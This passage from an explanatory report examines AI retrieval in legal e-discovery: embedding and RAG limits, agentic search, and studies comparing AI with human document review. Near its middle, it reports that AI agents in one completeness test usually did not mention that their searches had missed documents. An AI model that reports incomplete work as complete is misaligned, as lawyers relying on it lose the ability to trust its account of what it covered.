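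Such an order can be corrected by a reranker, a model that processes the question and a chunk together, whereas an embedding model processes them separately. The reranker can therefore detect when a chunk is on the right subject but doesn't answer the question. It is too slow to run on a whole collection, so the software applies it only to the best results of the first search. In Ankura's test, these were 50 of 491,482 chunks. If the first search finds 60 percent of the relevant chunks, the reranked list can't contain more than that. Reranking can only move those chunks up the list, and it doesn't always do so. In Keisha and colleagues' test, it improved the BM25 results but made the cosine results worse.

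### The Ankura study

Mao and colleagues compared five methods available in Microsoft's Azure AI Search: keyword search, keyword search with reranking, vector search, hybrid search, and hybrid search with reranking. For each question, the software retrieved 50 chunks and passed the top five to the language model GPT-4.1 mini, which wrote the answer. The researchers set the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero so that differences between answers would come from the retrieval. They then read the retrieved chunks and the answers for nine questions and described what went right or wrong.

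One question referred to a case by its number, "TO 98-103033, 32". The methods that used keywords found the emails, but vector search did not, because the number has no meaning for the embedding to represent. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) calls this kind of loss "lexical collapse", in which the model compresses a text of any length into a vector of fixed size and loses the exact words.

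The reverse happened with a question about projected orange production in Florida and its effect on the economy. Vector search found emails with specific forecasts. Keyword search found some information about the economic effects but missed the forecasts. Reranking the keyword results did not help, presumably because the forecasts were not among the 50 chunks that reached the reranker.

Reranking helped with a question about whether D&B Television did business in West Palm Beach. One email said that the company did business in South Florida. With keyword or vector search alone, the model missed this email, but the reranker moved it to the top. The same thing happened with a question about a person's nickname, "T-Squared", although keyword search also succeeded once the researchers put the nickname in quotation marks. Vector search failed with or without the quotation marks.

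The sixth question asked for emails that discussed differences between Jeb and George Bush on climate change, whatever their wording. Three methods reported finding nothing. The two hybrid methods cited emails by other people and described a "nuanced difference" between the brothers, but the researchers judged these emails only partly relevant.

The remaining three questions produced the most serious error. The researchers first asked for Jeb Bush's views on the H-1B visa program as governor. With keyword, vector and hybrid search without reranking, the language model answered that no such information was available. With both methods that used reranking, it attributed other people's positions to him, because the reranker had moved part of a speech by President George Bush into the top results and the model took the words to be Jeb's. The researchers then told the model to make sure that the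 views were Jeb's own, but the search returned the same chunk and the model repeated the mistake. The error disappeared only when they rewrote the question to exclude President Bush by name. They also changed "H-1B" to "H1B" at the same time, so the test doesn't show which change made the difference.

The passage and citation were real, but a lawyer who relied on the answer without opening the document would have attributed one brother's policy to the other. Mao and colleagues conclude that many errors blamed on hallucination begin in retrieval.

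Their examples show how each method can fail, but not how often. The researchers picked the questions to bring out differences between the methods, and several are variants of each other, so they cover only six subjects. The evaluation was qualitative, with no recall figures and no blind grading. All seven authors work for Ankura, which advises clients on legal technology. The paper spells the nickname in three ways, which matters in a test of exact matching. Ada-002 dates from 2022, and OpenAI had released successors almost two years before the study appeared in December 2025. A newer model might do better on the nickname, but it would still have to compress a case number into a vector along with everything else in a 2,000-token chunk.

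### The right clause from the wrong contract

A chunk's text can also fail to show which document it came from. Two companies' non-disclosure agreements may be identical except for the names and dates on the first page, so a chunk from the middle of one looks like a chunk from the middle of the other. Reuter and colleagues call the resulting error document-level retrieval mismatch and measure it as the share of retrieved chunks that don't come from the document containing the answer. In a pool of 362 documents, the rate for questions about non-disclosure agreements was over 95 percent.

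Part of that figure may come from the counting method. An agreement of 10,000 characters makes only 20 chunks of 500 characters. A search that returns 64 chunks, the largest number tested, must then take at least 44 of them from other documents, a mismatch of 69 percent even if it finds all 20 chunks of the right agreement. But the worked example shows a real mismatch. The question was whether Evelozcity's agreement allowed the other party to develop similar information independently, and the search returned the title of an agreement involving a different company, ROI Corporation.

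The proposed remedy requires little processing. A language model writes a summary of about 150 characters for each document, and the software puts it at the start of every chunk from that document before embedding the chunk. With the summaries added, the Evelozcity chunks began by naming the company and the purpose of the agreement, and the search returned one of the two correct passages. Across the four collections tested, the summaries roughly halved the mismatch rate, and the search found more of the correct text.

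The researchers also asked two legal experts to help design more detailed summaries, covering matters such as the term of the agreement and the governing law. The experts thought these summaries distinguished contracts better, but the summaries generally did not improve retrieval. In the Evelozcity case, they led to the right agreement but to its opening paragraph instead of the relevant passage. This may be because a dense summary dominates the embedding and obscures the chunk's own content. Adding BM25 helped little. Giving it three quarters of the weight reduced the average mismatch only from 19.3 to 18.2 percent, and the share of correct text found fell from 42 to 37 percent.

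If the question names a document, the software can instead search only that document. Keisha and colleagues built a program that matched the name in the question to a file. It identified the right file for 179 of 194 questions about non-disclosure agreements and for all 194 about mergers, but for only 80 of 194 about general commercial contracts, whose file names often had little to do with the question. It made no wrong matches, but it relied on the rigid wording of the test questions and became less accurate when the researchers rephrased them. In discovery, lawyers often don't know which document they are looking for.

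### The LIMIT result

Weller and colleagues asked whether embeddings have a more basic weakness. Each document is a fixed point in space, and a search can return only the points closest to the question. If each vector has few dimensions (numbers), some combinations of documents may never rank highest together, whatever the question.

Their theorem concerns *n* documents, each represented by one vector of length 1 in *d* dimensions. Suppose that for every possible set of *k* documents, there is a question vector that scores each document in the set at least 2γ higher than every document outside it. Then

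C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ, and therefore d ≥ log C(n, k) ÷ log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of such sets. The proof is a packing argument. Question vectors for different sets must lie at least 2γ apart, and only so many of them fit into a space of *d* dimensions. With a gap of 0.2 between the scores (γ = 0.1) and a million documents, the formula requires at least 12 dimensions for sets of two, 52 for sets of ten and 3,296 for sets of 1,000.

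LIMIT is a dataset for testing real models. It contains 50,000 short documents, each listing things that a fictional person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes apples?" Each question has exactly two correct documents. The correct documents all come from a group of 46, a size chosen because it yields 1,035 pairs, enough for each question to have a different pair. The best embedding models found less than 20 percent of the correct documents among their top 100 results, while BM25 was nearly perfect. In a version with only the 46 documents, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro read all of them at once and answered every question correctly, while the best embedding model put fewer than 60 percent of the correct documents in its top two.

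Several 2026 papers accept that the models failed but reject the explanation. In *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, Archish S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to retrieve any set of *k* documents if the gap between scores can be arbitrarily small. Five dimensions are therefore enough for LIMIT, and the failing models had at least 1,024. They number the documents and choose a polynomial of degree 2k that is positive at the numbers of the *k* wanted documents and negative at all the others. Its 2k + 1 coefficients form the question vector, and the powers of a document's number form that document's vector.

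Such tiny gaps would be useless in practice, because the slightest error in a vector would change the results. But *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) proves that achieving nearly the largest possible gap requires a number of dimensions that grows only with *k* times the logarithm of the number of documents. *R²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a large collection the gap is at most about 1 ÷ √k, regardless of the number of dimensions. A gap of 0.2 for every possible set is therefore impossible once the sets contain more than 25 documents, so no embedding could meet the condition behind the figure of 3,296 dimensions. In the running example, where the responsive set contains 20,000 of a million documents, the largest possible gap for sets of that size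 is about 0.007.

Of all the possible sets of documents, a lawsuit requires only the few dozen that match the parties' requests, and the documents in each set usually share a subject. A more practical obstacle is turning the question into the right vector. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, calculated the best possible vector for each question in 20 datasets with known answers. On nearly all the datasets, these ideal vectors retrieved at least 95 percent of the correct documents. The vectors that real embedding models produced rarely retrieved more than 50 percent and often less than 25. Extra training made the models almost perfect on the questions they were trained on, but the better of the two still found only about a quarter of the correct documents for new questions in a difficult reasoning set. Calculating the ideal vectors required knowing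 the answers, so these results show what the index could support rather than what any tool could achieve today.

Archish S and colleagues had more success with extra training on LIMIT itself, which raised recall in the top ten from about 1 to 40 percent, but the model's performance on ordinary web questions then dropped by more than 40 percent. Models that store a separate vector for each token did far better on LIMIT. Garg and Shiragur (2026) prove in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* that, for some collections, such models need exponentially less space than single-vector models to rank every relevant document above the irrelevant ones. However, their indexes are usually larger and take more work to search.

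A litigator might ask a question very similar to those in LIMIT, such as which of 50,000 personnel files mention a certain supplier. Keyword search would be the better tool for that question.

The problem grows with the size of the collection. If one irrelevant chunk in 100,000 scores higher than a particular responsive chunk, about one will rank ahead of it in a collection of 100,000 chunks and about 50 in a collection of five million, enough to push it out of the top 50. Researchers call this "drowning". When Archish S and colleagues added about a million unrelated web passages to a collection of scientific abstracts, recall in the top ten fell by roughly 20 percent.

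### "Similar in meaning" and "responsive"

Discovery requests often ask for all documents concerning a subject, and similarity of meaning is a reasonable proxy for whether a document concerns that subject. But whether a document is responsive can also depend on who sent it, when, and what was happening at the time. A tool can use metadata to filter by date range or sender before it ranks the documents, but other conditions are harder to express as a filter.

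If executives call their price-fixing meetings "the book club", an embedding model places their emails near messages about novels and far from a question about agreements with competitors. Keyword search also misses these emails until someone learns the code, but then it finds every email that contains the phrase. Names cause a similar problem, as the nickname in Ankura's test suggests. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that common embedding models have predictable blind spots for particular entities.

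One-line emails have the opposite problem, since they contain almost nothing to embed. "Fine, go ahead" may be the most important message in a case if it approves the sale of a faulty part. The search can find it if the email quotes the message it answers, because the chunk then includes the topic. But if the software has stripped out quoted text to avoid duplicates, the reply is hard to distinguish from thousands of others.

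Evidence may be split between an email and its attachment. A spreadsheet of failed tests may show that a fault existed, while the email that says "see attached" shows who knew about it. The email's text is unlikely to rank highly for any question about the fault, so the tool has to retrieve it by following the recorded link from the spreadsheet. Adding the email's subject line and sender to each chunk of the attachment might help as Reuter and colleagues' summaries do, but they tested their method only on contracts and privacy policies.

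Embedding models are also poor at negation. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated an earlier test in which most retrieval models ranked documents no better than chance when the right order depended on a negation. Among newer systems, only rerankers that read the question together with the documents performed reasonably well. This weakness does little harm when a request covers all documents about safety tests, because "we tested the valve" and "we never tested the valve" are both responsive. It matters more when a lawyer asks whether the company tested the valve. If dozens of routine test reports rank highest, the one email saying that the tests never happened may not reach the language model.

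## Retrieval-augmented generation and its reading limit

The reading limit of a RAG tool is the largest number of chunks or documents that its language model reads for one question. Everlaw states a limit of 50 documents and Reveal states a limit of 20 excerpts, and neither limit increases with the size of the collection.

### One question, step by step

Relativity's *Assist (aiR Assist)*, the product's documentation as of September 2026, explains how a lawyer can ask the tool a question such as "When did the engineers first hear about the fault?" (The company has since shortened the tool's name to Assist.) The lawyer first chooses an index, which covers up to 300,000 documents from a saved search. A workspace can hold five indexes, or at most 1.5 million documents, so a case with two million does not fit. Each question can be put to only one index.

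A language model then reads the question and plans the search. According to Relativity's *Intent detection*, the tool may search, prompt the lawyer to clarify an ambiguous question, or refuse a request outside its scope, such as one for a legal opinion. If it searches, the model writes one or more queries, which for this question might be "valve crack reported to engineering" and "engineers told about defect". The software runs them against the index and passes the best passages to the model with the original question and a standing set of instructions. The model writes an answer with links to the documents it cites. The response panel also lists the searches, so the lawyer can see how the model interpreted the question.

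Everlaw's Deep Dive works much the same way but adds a step before writing the answer. In August 2025 the legal technology site LawNext described a demonstration in which the tool extracted individual facts from the selected documents, scored their relevance, and then composed an answer. Everlaw states that Deep Dive searches all the documents, retrieves up to 200 as possibly relevant and analyzes up to 50 of those. At the demonstration, chief executive AJ Shankar said the initial selection was roughly 10,000 documents, but the final number was again about 50. He called this limit a design choice, because a larger set contains a smaller proportion of useful facts.

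Reveal's limit is lower. According to its *Ask FAQ*, Ask returns up to 100 documents, but the model reads at most 20 excerpts, several of which may come from the same document. Relativity's current list of limits covers the size of indexes and documents but omits the number of passages per answer. In October 2025, when an index could hold only 50,000 documents, Relativity said an answer could include up to 25 references.

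Assist skips any file with more than 5 MB of extracted text, and according to Relativity's *Frequently asked questions*, these files do not appear in the error report. A lawyer could therefore query an index without learning that the longest documents are missing from it.

### The ceiling on a single answer

Let L be the number of documents the model reads and R the number of responsive documents in the collection. The model can't read more responsive documents than it reads documents, so the share of the responsive documents behind one answer is at most

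L ÷ R

If 5,000 documents are responsive and the model reads 50, its answer can draw on at most 1 percent of the responsive documents, even with a perfect ranking. With an imperfect ranking, the share is precision × L ÷ R, where L is the number of documents the model reads and R is the number of responsive documents. If only 30 of the 50 are responsive, the share is 0.6 percent. In the running example, which has 20,000 responsive documents, the maximum is 0.25 percent.

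The maximum share of responsive documents that a model can read falls as the collection grows. At a richness of 2 percent, a collection of 50,000 documents contains 1,000 responsive ones, and a model that reads 50 documents could cover at most 5 percent of them. In a collection of ten million, the same model could cover at most 0.025 percent. Everlaw says it has tested Deep Dive on more than ten million documents "with positive results". That may well be true of the answers, but the tool read no more documents for each question than it would have read in a small collection.

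A lawyer can ask more questions, but coverage grows slowly. Reading all 5,000 responsive documents would take at least 100 questions, even if no document came up twice. If each question drew 50 of the 5,000 at random, the expected coverage after *m* questions would be 1 − 0.99ᵐ, or 63 percent after 100 questions and 95 percent after about 300. The results of real questions about one subject probably overlap much more than random draws, because a document that ranks high for one wording tends to rank high for the next.

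The list of retrieved documents can be longer than the set the model reads. Everlaw's list of 200 would raise the ceiling to 4 percent. Reveal also documents a version of Ask that displays every passage with a similarity score of at least 30 percent but bases its written answer on no more than 20 passages. That list has no fixed ceiling, but it is an ordinary ranked search result that somebody has to read.

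### Which questions survive the limit

Despite its reading limit, the tool can still answer a question such as "Did any engineer warn about the valve before the launch?", because one email is enough to justify a yes and the lawyer can open it and check. The tool is more likely to find such an email when there are several. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of reaching the model, the chance that at least one does is 10 percent when only one email contains the warning and 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent, when 20 do.

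How often a tool finds a single email depends heavily on how specific the question is. In *EnronQA*, Ryan, Xu and colleagues (2025) used language models to write 528,304 questions, each answerable from a single email, about 103,638 Enron emails. BM25 keyword ranking put the right email in the top five for 87.5 percent of the questions. Given those five emails, GPT-4o answered about 81 percent of the questions correctly. Having the model rewrite the question as a search query made little difference.

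These results are good, but the test conditions were favorable. Ryan and colleagues kept only questions specific enough for a model to pick out the right email from ten similar ones, so the questions tend to contain the names that keyword search relies on. A lawyer in the first week of a case often doesn't know those names. The researchers also removed most emails of fewer than 50 words, so the test barely covers one-line approvals.

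The same question is much harder to answer when the true answer is no. If Deep Dive finds too little evidence, it reports that it discovered no promising answers. This message describes the search results, so it would also appear if a warning email existed but ranked too low. The lawyer has no document to open to check a no, whereas opening one document is enough to check a yes.

Other questions fail even if many relevant documents reach the model, because the answer depends on every relevant document. The model can't list or count all the emails about the fault if there are more than it can read. To establish that a manager never objected, someone has to consider everything the manager wrote on the subject, since the search may have ranked the one message containing an objection too low. The question of when the engineers *first* heard of the fault has the same weakness. If the model reads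 emails from March onward and the search misses one from January, it will answer "March" and cite real emails as support.

Relativity's *Best practices* covers much of this. Its table of unsupported prompts includes "Find me all examples of [issue]", requests for all conversations between two people, and requests for the earliest email referencing a term. The last is unsupported because the retrieved set may not include the earliest email. The document also advises against using Assist to add up invoices. It suggests another wording for each prompt, but some of these are less helpful than they look. For example, it suggests replacing the request for the earliest email with a question about what evidence there is of the term being discussed. The tool can answer that, but the lawyer still doesn't know which email came first.

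The same company says Assist can be used to check an opponent's production against the requests "to identify gaps". Here too, failing to find a document does little to prove that it is missing. The tool could still help reviewers decide where to look, for instance if it finds an email that mentions a report but a second search doesn't find the report.

*Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions* (Koshorek, Granot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an answer based on incomplete reading. A standard RAG system was asked for the average number of goals per tournament in articles on 22 soccer World Cups. It retrieved information on only 13 tournaments, averaged their goals and reported 133.8. The correct figure was 123.64. The arithmetic was right and the result looks plausible, so to catch the error a reader would have to notice that the answer listed 13 tournaments instead of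 22.

Such failures also have causes other than the reading limit. *Towards Global Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested systems on *GlobalQA*, a set of more than 13,000 questions about some 2,000 résumés that require counting, sorting and finding the highest or lowest values. No question required more than 50 documents, yet the best existing method had an F1 of 1.51 out of 100. Luo and colleagues attribute the low scores to chunking that separates a value from its label, irrelevant passages that crowd out useful ones, and poor arithmetic. Their own system filtered whole documents and left the counting to ordinary software, but reached only 6.63. The language model was small by current standards, so stronger models would probably do better, but raising a tool's limit from 50 documents to 500 would not by itself make it good at counting.

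### How RAG differs from other kinds of review

Vendors sell several of these methods on the same platform, often under similar names.

| Method | What it reads | What it produces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG | Software compares the question with indexed chunks; a language model reads the top few dozen | A written answer with citations | Building the index, then a small amount per question |
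| Per-document AI review | A language model reads every document in the set | A label for every document | A model call for every document |
| TAR | A classifier scores every document; lawyers read the training examples and the top of the ranking | A ranking or a yes/no decision for every document | Lawyers' reading time |
| Long-context reading | A language model reads the whole set in a single prompt | A written answer | Processing the whole set, usually again for each question |

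Per-document review requires a language model to read far more text than answering a question with RAG does. Suppose the million documents in the running example average 500 tokens each. In a per-document review, the language model must process 500 million tokens, plus the instructions that accompany each document. A RAG tool that reads 50 whole documents processes 25,000 tokens per question, so a legal team could ask 20,000 questions before its model had processed as much text as in one review. The embedding model does process all 500 million tokens, but only once, and embedding takes much less computation than having a language model read the text.

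Prices reflect this. Relativity includes Assist at no extra charge in two kinds of contract, and Everlaw charges AI credits to enroll documents in Deep Dive. For per-document review, vendors usually charge by the document.

Per-document review produces a decision on every document that lawyers can count, sample and dispute. It can be used to list every email about the fault, subject to errors in the labels. According to Relativity, recall and precision apply to its aiR for Review because it works on a defined set of documents with right and wrong decisions, whereas Assist has no fixed set of retrieved documents over which to measure coverage. At the Everlaw demonstration, Shankar told the audience not to use Deep Dive for relevance or privilege review because those tasks require "casting wide nets".

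TAR also covers every document, but its classifier cannot answer questions such as what happened in March. Lawyers can use TAR first to reduce a million documents to the 40,000 most likely to be responsive, then use a RAG tool to question only those, so that irrelevant documents no longer crowd useful ones out of the search results. RAG can also help lawyers prepare a per-document review. Relativity suggests using Assist to find candidates for the sample set used in that preparation.

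Long-context reading has no retrieval step, so a ranking error can't exclude a document. However, the model's context window limits how much text it can process at once. With a window of 700,000 tokens, the model could read 1,400 of the documents in the example, or 0.14 percent of the collection. When Koshorek and colleagues put as much of the World Cup collection as possible into one prompt, the model covered 8 of the 22 tournaments and gave an average of 119.25.

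Models cannot always use text easily, even when it fits in the prompt. Ryan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, 1,000 facts from the Enron emails and asked questions about them. It answered 79 percent correctly with all the facts in its prompt, and 89 percent when a search first selected the 100 facts closest to the question. The weakness may be smaller in newer models. Long-context reading is attractive for a few hundred key documents because the lawyer knows exactly what text the model was given.

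### Agentic search

In the simplest RAG tool, the search ends before the model starts to reason about the answer, but agentic search lets the model search again as it reasons. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula et al., 2026) describes agentic search as a loop in which the model repeatedly chooses an action, such as searching, using another tool or reasoning about the results, and adds the outcome to its working memory. The loop runs until the model ends it or reaches a fixed number of steps.

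Everlaw's *Beta*, the guide to a trial version of Deep Dive, gives the example question "What did Alex Carter know, and when did he know it?" Deep Dive splits this into several questions, searches for each and may search again after processing the results. The lawyer can inspect a log of these searches. Deep Dive sometimes answers follow-up questions from facts it has already retrieved, so Everlaw advises users to write "research" if they want it to search the documents again.

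Searching again helps most when the first search misses the correct document. In *Bridging Static and Agentic RAG for Taiwanese Historical Question Answering* (2026), the agentic system found the correct document only after the first round for 18 of 120 questions, and on those 18 it gave better answers on average than a single search. In one case, the model had dropped a date from its query and kept retrieving a useless passage, then found the right one after restoring the date. In another, further searches led it from good evidence to plausible but wrong evidence.

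Microsoft's *AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain from letting a model search, look for words within a document, open it and summarize its notes. On difficult questions from online forums, the share of correct documents ranked first rose from 8.4 percent with a single search to 49.6 percent. Part of this gain reflects a weak starting point, since the company's search engine favors speed over quality and the best embedding model alone scored 27.8 percent. The agent used 2.6 times as many tokens as the single search. Waiting times can grow much more. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) reports an average of 107 seconds per question for agentic retrieval, compared with 0.67 seconds for standard retrieval.

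A lawyer preparing to question a witness wants the right document to come up first, but that result is little evidence that a search found every responsive document. The Microsoft system allows 15 steps by default, and one search step can run five queries with ten results each, so it could retrieve at most 750 documents, most of them only as snippets. If 5,000 documents were responsive, that would raise the maximum share it could find from 1 to 15 percent. In practice, it made fewer than five tool calls per question.

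Results are less encouraging on tests that require many documents. *ScholarQuest* (2026) measured how well agents find academic papers on a topic. The best agent found 41 percent of the correct papers when there were 5 to 25 of them, but only 28 percent when there were 151 to 200. It still found a larger number of papers on the broad topics.

Hasson, Chakravarty and colleagues (2026) tested an agent in *ScalableRAG* that could search by keyword or meaning and read the chunks it found. It scored about 75 out of 100 on ordinary questions but 32 on questions that required counting or comparing across 50 hotel descriptions, even though it could have read them all. The researchers' own system scored 72 on the hotel questions because it could build complete sets, such as every document matching "airport shuttle", save them under a name, combine them and have software count the members. However,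 a set includes only documents that match the pattern the model chose, so this one would miss a hotel that "collects guests from the terminal", and the software's exact count would be wrong. This is the same vocabulary problem as in the STAIRS study.

In the most direct test of completeness, Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (*MExAS*, November 2026) asked agents to find every matching document in ten collections of roughly 4,700 to 291,000 documents. Three collections were legal, and each had a different target: court decisions that came with an incorrect statement of what an earlier case had held, passages that relied on a particular case, with the citation hidden, and contract clauses of a given type. The agents could open any file and write programs to process the whole collection, so no product's reading limit applied.

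| System | Average recall | Average precision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol agent | 62.8% | 64.9% | $36 |
| GPT-6 Astra agent | 69.6% | 65.0% | $173 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 agent | 81.9% | 60.9% | $317 |
| GPT-6 Luna reading every document | 80.8% | 43.5% | $29 |

The two OpenAI agents mostly read a small sample, wrote rules for recognizing matching documents and ran those rules over the rest. They processed text amounting to only 6 to 8 percent of the collections. Their average recall fell from 80 and 84 percent on a tenth of each collection to 48 and 53 percent on the whole. In three tasks, two of them legal, 84 to 98 percent of the missed documents had never reached the model. When most of a matching document's text did reach the model, the agent returned the document 91 percent of the time. Failing to read documents was therefore a much bigger problem than misjudging them.

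The Claude agent's recall barely fell as the collections grew, because in nearly every run it divided the work among dozens of copies of a smaller model. For most tasks, those copies read the documents in batches, which amounts to an expensive form of per-document review. The last system in the table, a simple program that had a cheap model read every document, matched the Claude agent's recall at less than a tenth of the cost, though with more false positives. Zhang and colleagues suggest having a stronger model recheck the cheap model's selections. On the hidden-citation task, the Claude agent first filtered the passages by keyword, and most of those it missed were never read by a model.

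These percentages would not carry over directly to a lawsuit. The researchers adapted existing datasets, none of which consisted of a company's emails. Between 4 and 8 percent of the documents matched, a higher richness than in many lawsuits. An agent on a litigation platform may also be limited to a search box and unable to open every file.

The agents' final messages did not reliably indicate how much they had missed. In 184 of 200 runs, the OpenAI agents did not mention that their search was incomplete. The Claude agent, which had read far more, said in 72 of 100 runs that its results might be incomplete, and mentioned a narrower limitation in 27 others.

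## Reference judgments and the comparative tests of AI review

Nobody can calculate recall until someone has decided which documents are responsive. Unlike the datasets that Zhang and colleagues used to test AI agents, litigation documents don't come with answers, so anyone who tests a review tool on them has to ask lawyers to read some, treat the lawyers' decisions as correct, and score the tool by how closely it matches them. Some researchers now use a second AI model as the judge, which raises other problems. People often call these reference judgments "ground truth", although they are opinions about how a request applies to a document.

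A comparative test cannot show that AI outperforms human reviewers if it counts those reviewers' decisions as correct. HaystackID's *Tuning GenAI Based Systems to Enhance Doc Review* (2025), a vendor's test of AI review, did this with about 30,000 documents that the company's own team had already reviewed by conventional methods. HaystackID acknowledged that human review is imperfect but did not examine whether the people or the AI made the worse errors. In a test like this, a responsive email that the AI finds and the reviewers overlooked counts as a false positive. A tool that reproduced all of the reviewers' decisions, including their mistakes, would score 100 percent. The result is still useful to a firm that was satisfied with the earlier review.

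### How much reviewers disagree

Researchers usually measure agreement between two reviewers by their overlap, also known as the Jaccard index:

overlap = documents both marked responsive ÷ documents at least one marked responsive

Suppose Anna and Ben read the same 1,000 documents. Anna marks 60 as responsive, Ben marks 50, and 40 documents are on both lists. Together they mark 70 different documents, so their overlap is 40 ÷ 70, or 0.57. Overlap leaves out the 930 documents that neither marked as responsive, most of which are probably easy to judge. If those are included, Anna and Ben agree on 970 of the 1,000 documents.

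If Anna's decisions are the reference, Ben has a recall of 67 percent (40 of 60) and a precision of 80 percent (40 of 50). If Ben's are the reference, Anna has a recall of 80 percent and a precision of 67 percent. In general, 1 ÷ overlap = 1 ÷ recall + 1 ÷ precision − 1. When both reviewers mark the same number of documents, recall and precision both equal 2 × overlap ÷ (1 + overlap).

Cormack and Grossman collected overlap figures from earlier research. The last column applies the formula above to them.

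| Whose decisions | Overlap | Recall and precision, if both marked equally many |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviewers and each of two later teams, US Justice Department merger inquiry | 0.163 and 0.158 | 28% and 27% |
| A primary judge and each of two others, all retired analysts | 0.295 and 0.350 | 46% and 52% |
| One state archivist at two different times, records under legal hold | 0.806 | 89% |
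| The same archivist, restricted records | 0.642 | 78% |
| The same archivist, public records | 0.602 | 75% |

If two professional reviewers were scored against each other, each could therefore appear to miss half or more of the responsive documents. Even the archivist, scored against his own earlier decisions, would appear to miss between a tenth and a quarter. A tool that reaches 85 percent recall against one expert may agree with that expert about as well as the expert's own decisions from another day would, and the same output could score 50 percent against someone else.

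Reviewers can disagree even when all of them are careful. For example, a request for all documents "concerning the safety of the valve" might or might not cover an invitation to a meeting on that subject, and Cormack and Grossman stress that both answers can be reasonable.

### An early test in a live lawsuit

In *Beyond the Bar* (2024), Omrani, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the written instructions that a team of contract attorneys had received at the start of a real case. The collection held about 134,000 documents, and the case's senior attorneys supplied the reference judgments by coding a sample of 547. GPT-4 had an estimated recall of 96 percent and precision of 60 percent, compared with 55 percent and 91 percent for the contract attorneys. All the researchers worked for Redgrave Data or for Relativity, whose product the test helped to develop.

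The senior attorneys saw both the contract attorneys' decisions and GPT-4's output before deciding. The researchers defended this on the grounds that senior attorneys settle disagreements this way in practice, but it means they had read arguments from GPT-4 and not from the contract attorneys. Much of the result depends on a sample of 90 documents that the contract attorneys had rejected and GPT-4 had selected. The senior attorneys sided with GPT-4 on 38 of them. Scaled up to the collection, those 38 represent about 23,000 documents, more than two fifths of the estimated responsive total. If GPT-4's explanations had wrongly persuaded the senior attorneys in 10 of the 38 cases, the contract attorneys' true recall would be about 62 percent instead of 55.

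### The Redgrave study

The law firm Redgrave avoided this problem in a June 2026 working paper, *Generative AI for Complex Document Review*, by having its expert judge the documents blind. Robert Keeling and three colleagues compared two reviews of the same 45,004 documents from the drug maker Mallinckrodt, which are part of a public archive on the opioid industry. In one review, Relativity's aiR for Review labeled every document according to a lawyer's written prompt. In the other, 24 contract reviewers worked through the documents in the order Relativity's active-learning software proposed.

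The test was deliberately hard. According to Keeling's *Results Are In*, a document about opioid sales was responsive only if it contained evidence of compliance with federal requirements on drug marketing and controlled substances, or of violation or reckless disregard of them. Cimplifi, the e-discovery company that ran the managed review, states in *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) that its reviewers did not know they were part of a study, so they had no reason to work differently from usual.

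The expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either result and marked 73 as responsive. The document counts below follow from the published percentages.

| | aiR for Review | Managed review with active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled documents selected | 224 | 120 |
| Selected documents the expert called responsive | 64 of 73 | 47 of 73 |
| Recall (95% interval) | 87.7% (77.9–94.2) | 64.4% (52.3–75.3) |
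| Precision (95% interval) | 28.6% (22.8–35.0) | 39.2% (30.4–48.4) |
| Elusion | 1% | 3% |
| Human time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

The two intervals for recall do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Across the whole collection, aiR found an estimated 765 more responsive documents than the managed review and selected about 3,900 more non-responsive ones. Keeling argues that selecting more documents is often worth the extra reading when a missed document could change the case. The results support his argument here, since reviewers would read about six documents for each additional responsive one. In the Irish insurance case, O'Halloran and colleagues told their reviewers to continue until they had to read more than 20.

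The 18 hours cover the lawyer's work with aiR but not a human check of the documents aiR selected, which would number about 10,000. At the managed team's pace of 30 to 40 documents an hour, that check would take another 250 to 330 hours. The total would still be far less than 1,123 hours, but the saving would be smaller than the 98 percent that Relativity's *Putting Gen AI to the Test* advertises.

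The managed review had also passed its own quality check, the elusion sample that implied 100 percent recall. In a passage that ACEDS reproduces, the working paper explains that when a reviewer wrongly rejects a responsive document, the sample cannot reveal the mistake and the software learns from the wrong label.

The 100 percent figure was nearly correct for the software, which sent the reviewers 71 of the expert's 73 responsive documents. The reviewers rejected 24 of those 71, so their decisions caused almost all of the loss. However, the software captured the 71 by sending the reviewers 76 percent of the collection (34,409 of 45,004 documents).

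### Cormack and Grossman's reanalysis

Redgrave gave its data to Gordon Cormack and Maura Grossman, who published a reanalysis. They argue that the two recall figures measure different tasks. The managed review was what they call "filtered", meaning that a document counted as found only if the software selected it and a reviewer then agreed. aiR's review was "unfiltered" because its selections counted as found without any human check.

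The contract reviewers eventually coded all 45,004 documents, including the 10,595 that the software had set aside, so Cormack and Grossman could calculate how each method would have scored under either rule.

| Recall against the expert | aiR for Review | Active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered: reviewers have the final say | 59.5% | 64% |
| Unfiltered: the software's selection stands | 88% | 97.2% |

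The reviewers rejected 34 percent of the documents that the expert called responsive, so no tool could exceed about 66 percent recall if these reviewers had to approve its selections. Under that rule, aiR's recall drops from 88 to 59.5 percent, slightly below active learning.

The 97.2 percent recall in the lower row counts all 34,409 documents that the older software sent to the reviewers. It is not a decisive win for that software, because picking that many documents at random would already give a recall of 76 percent. The precision would be about 9 percent. Cormack and Grossman themselves say that a review of this kind would probably be disproportionate because of its cost.

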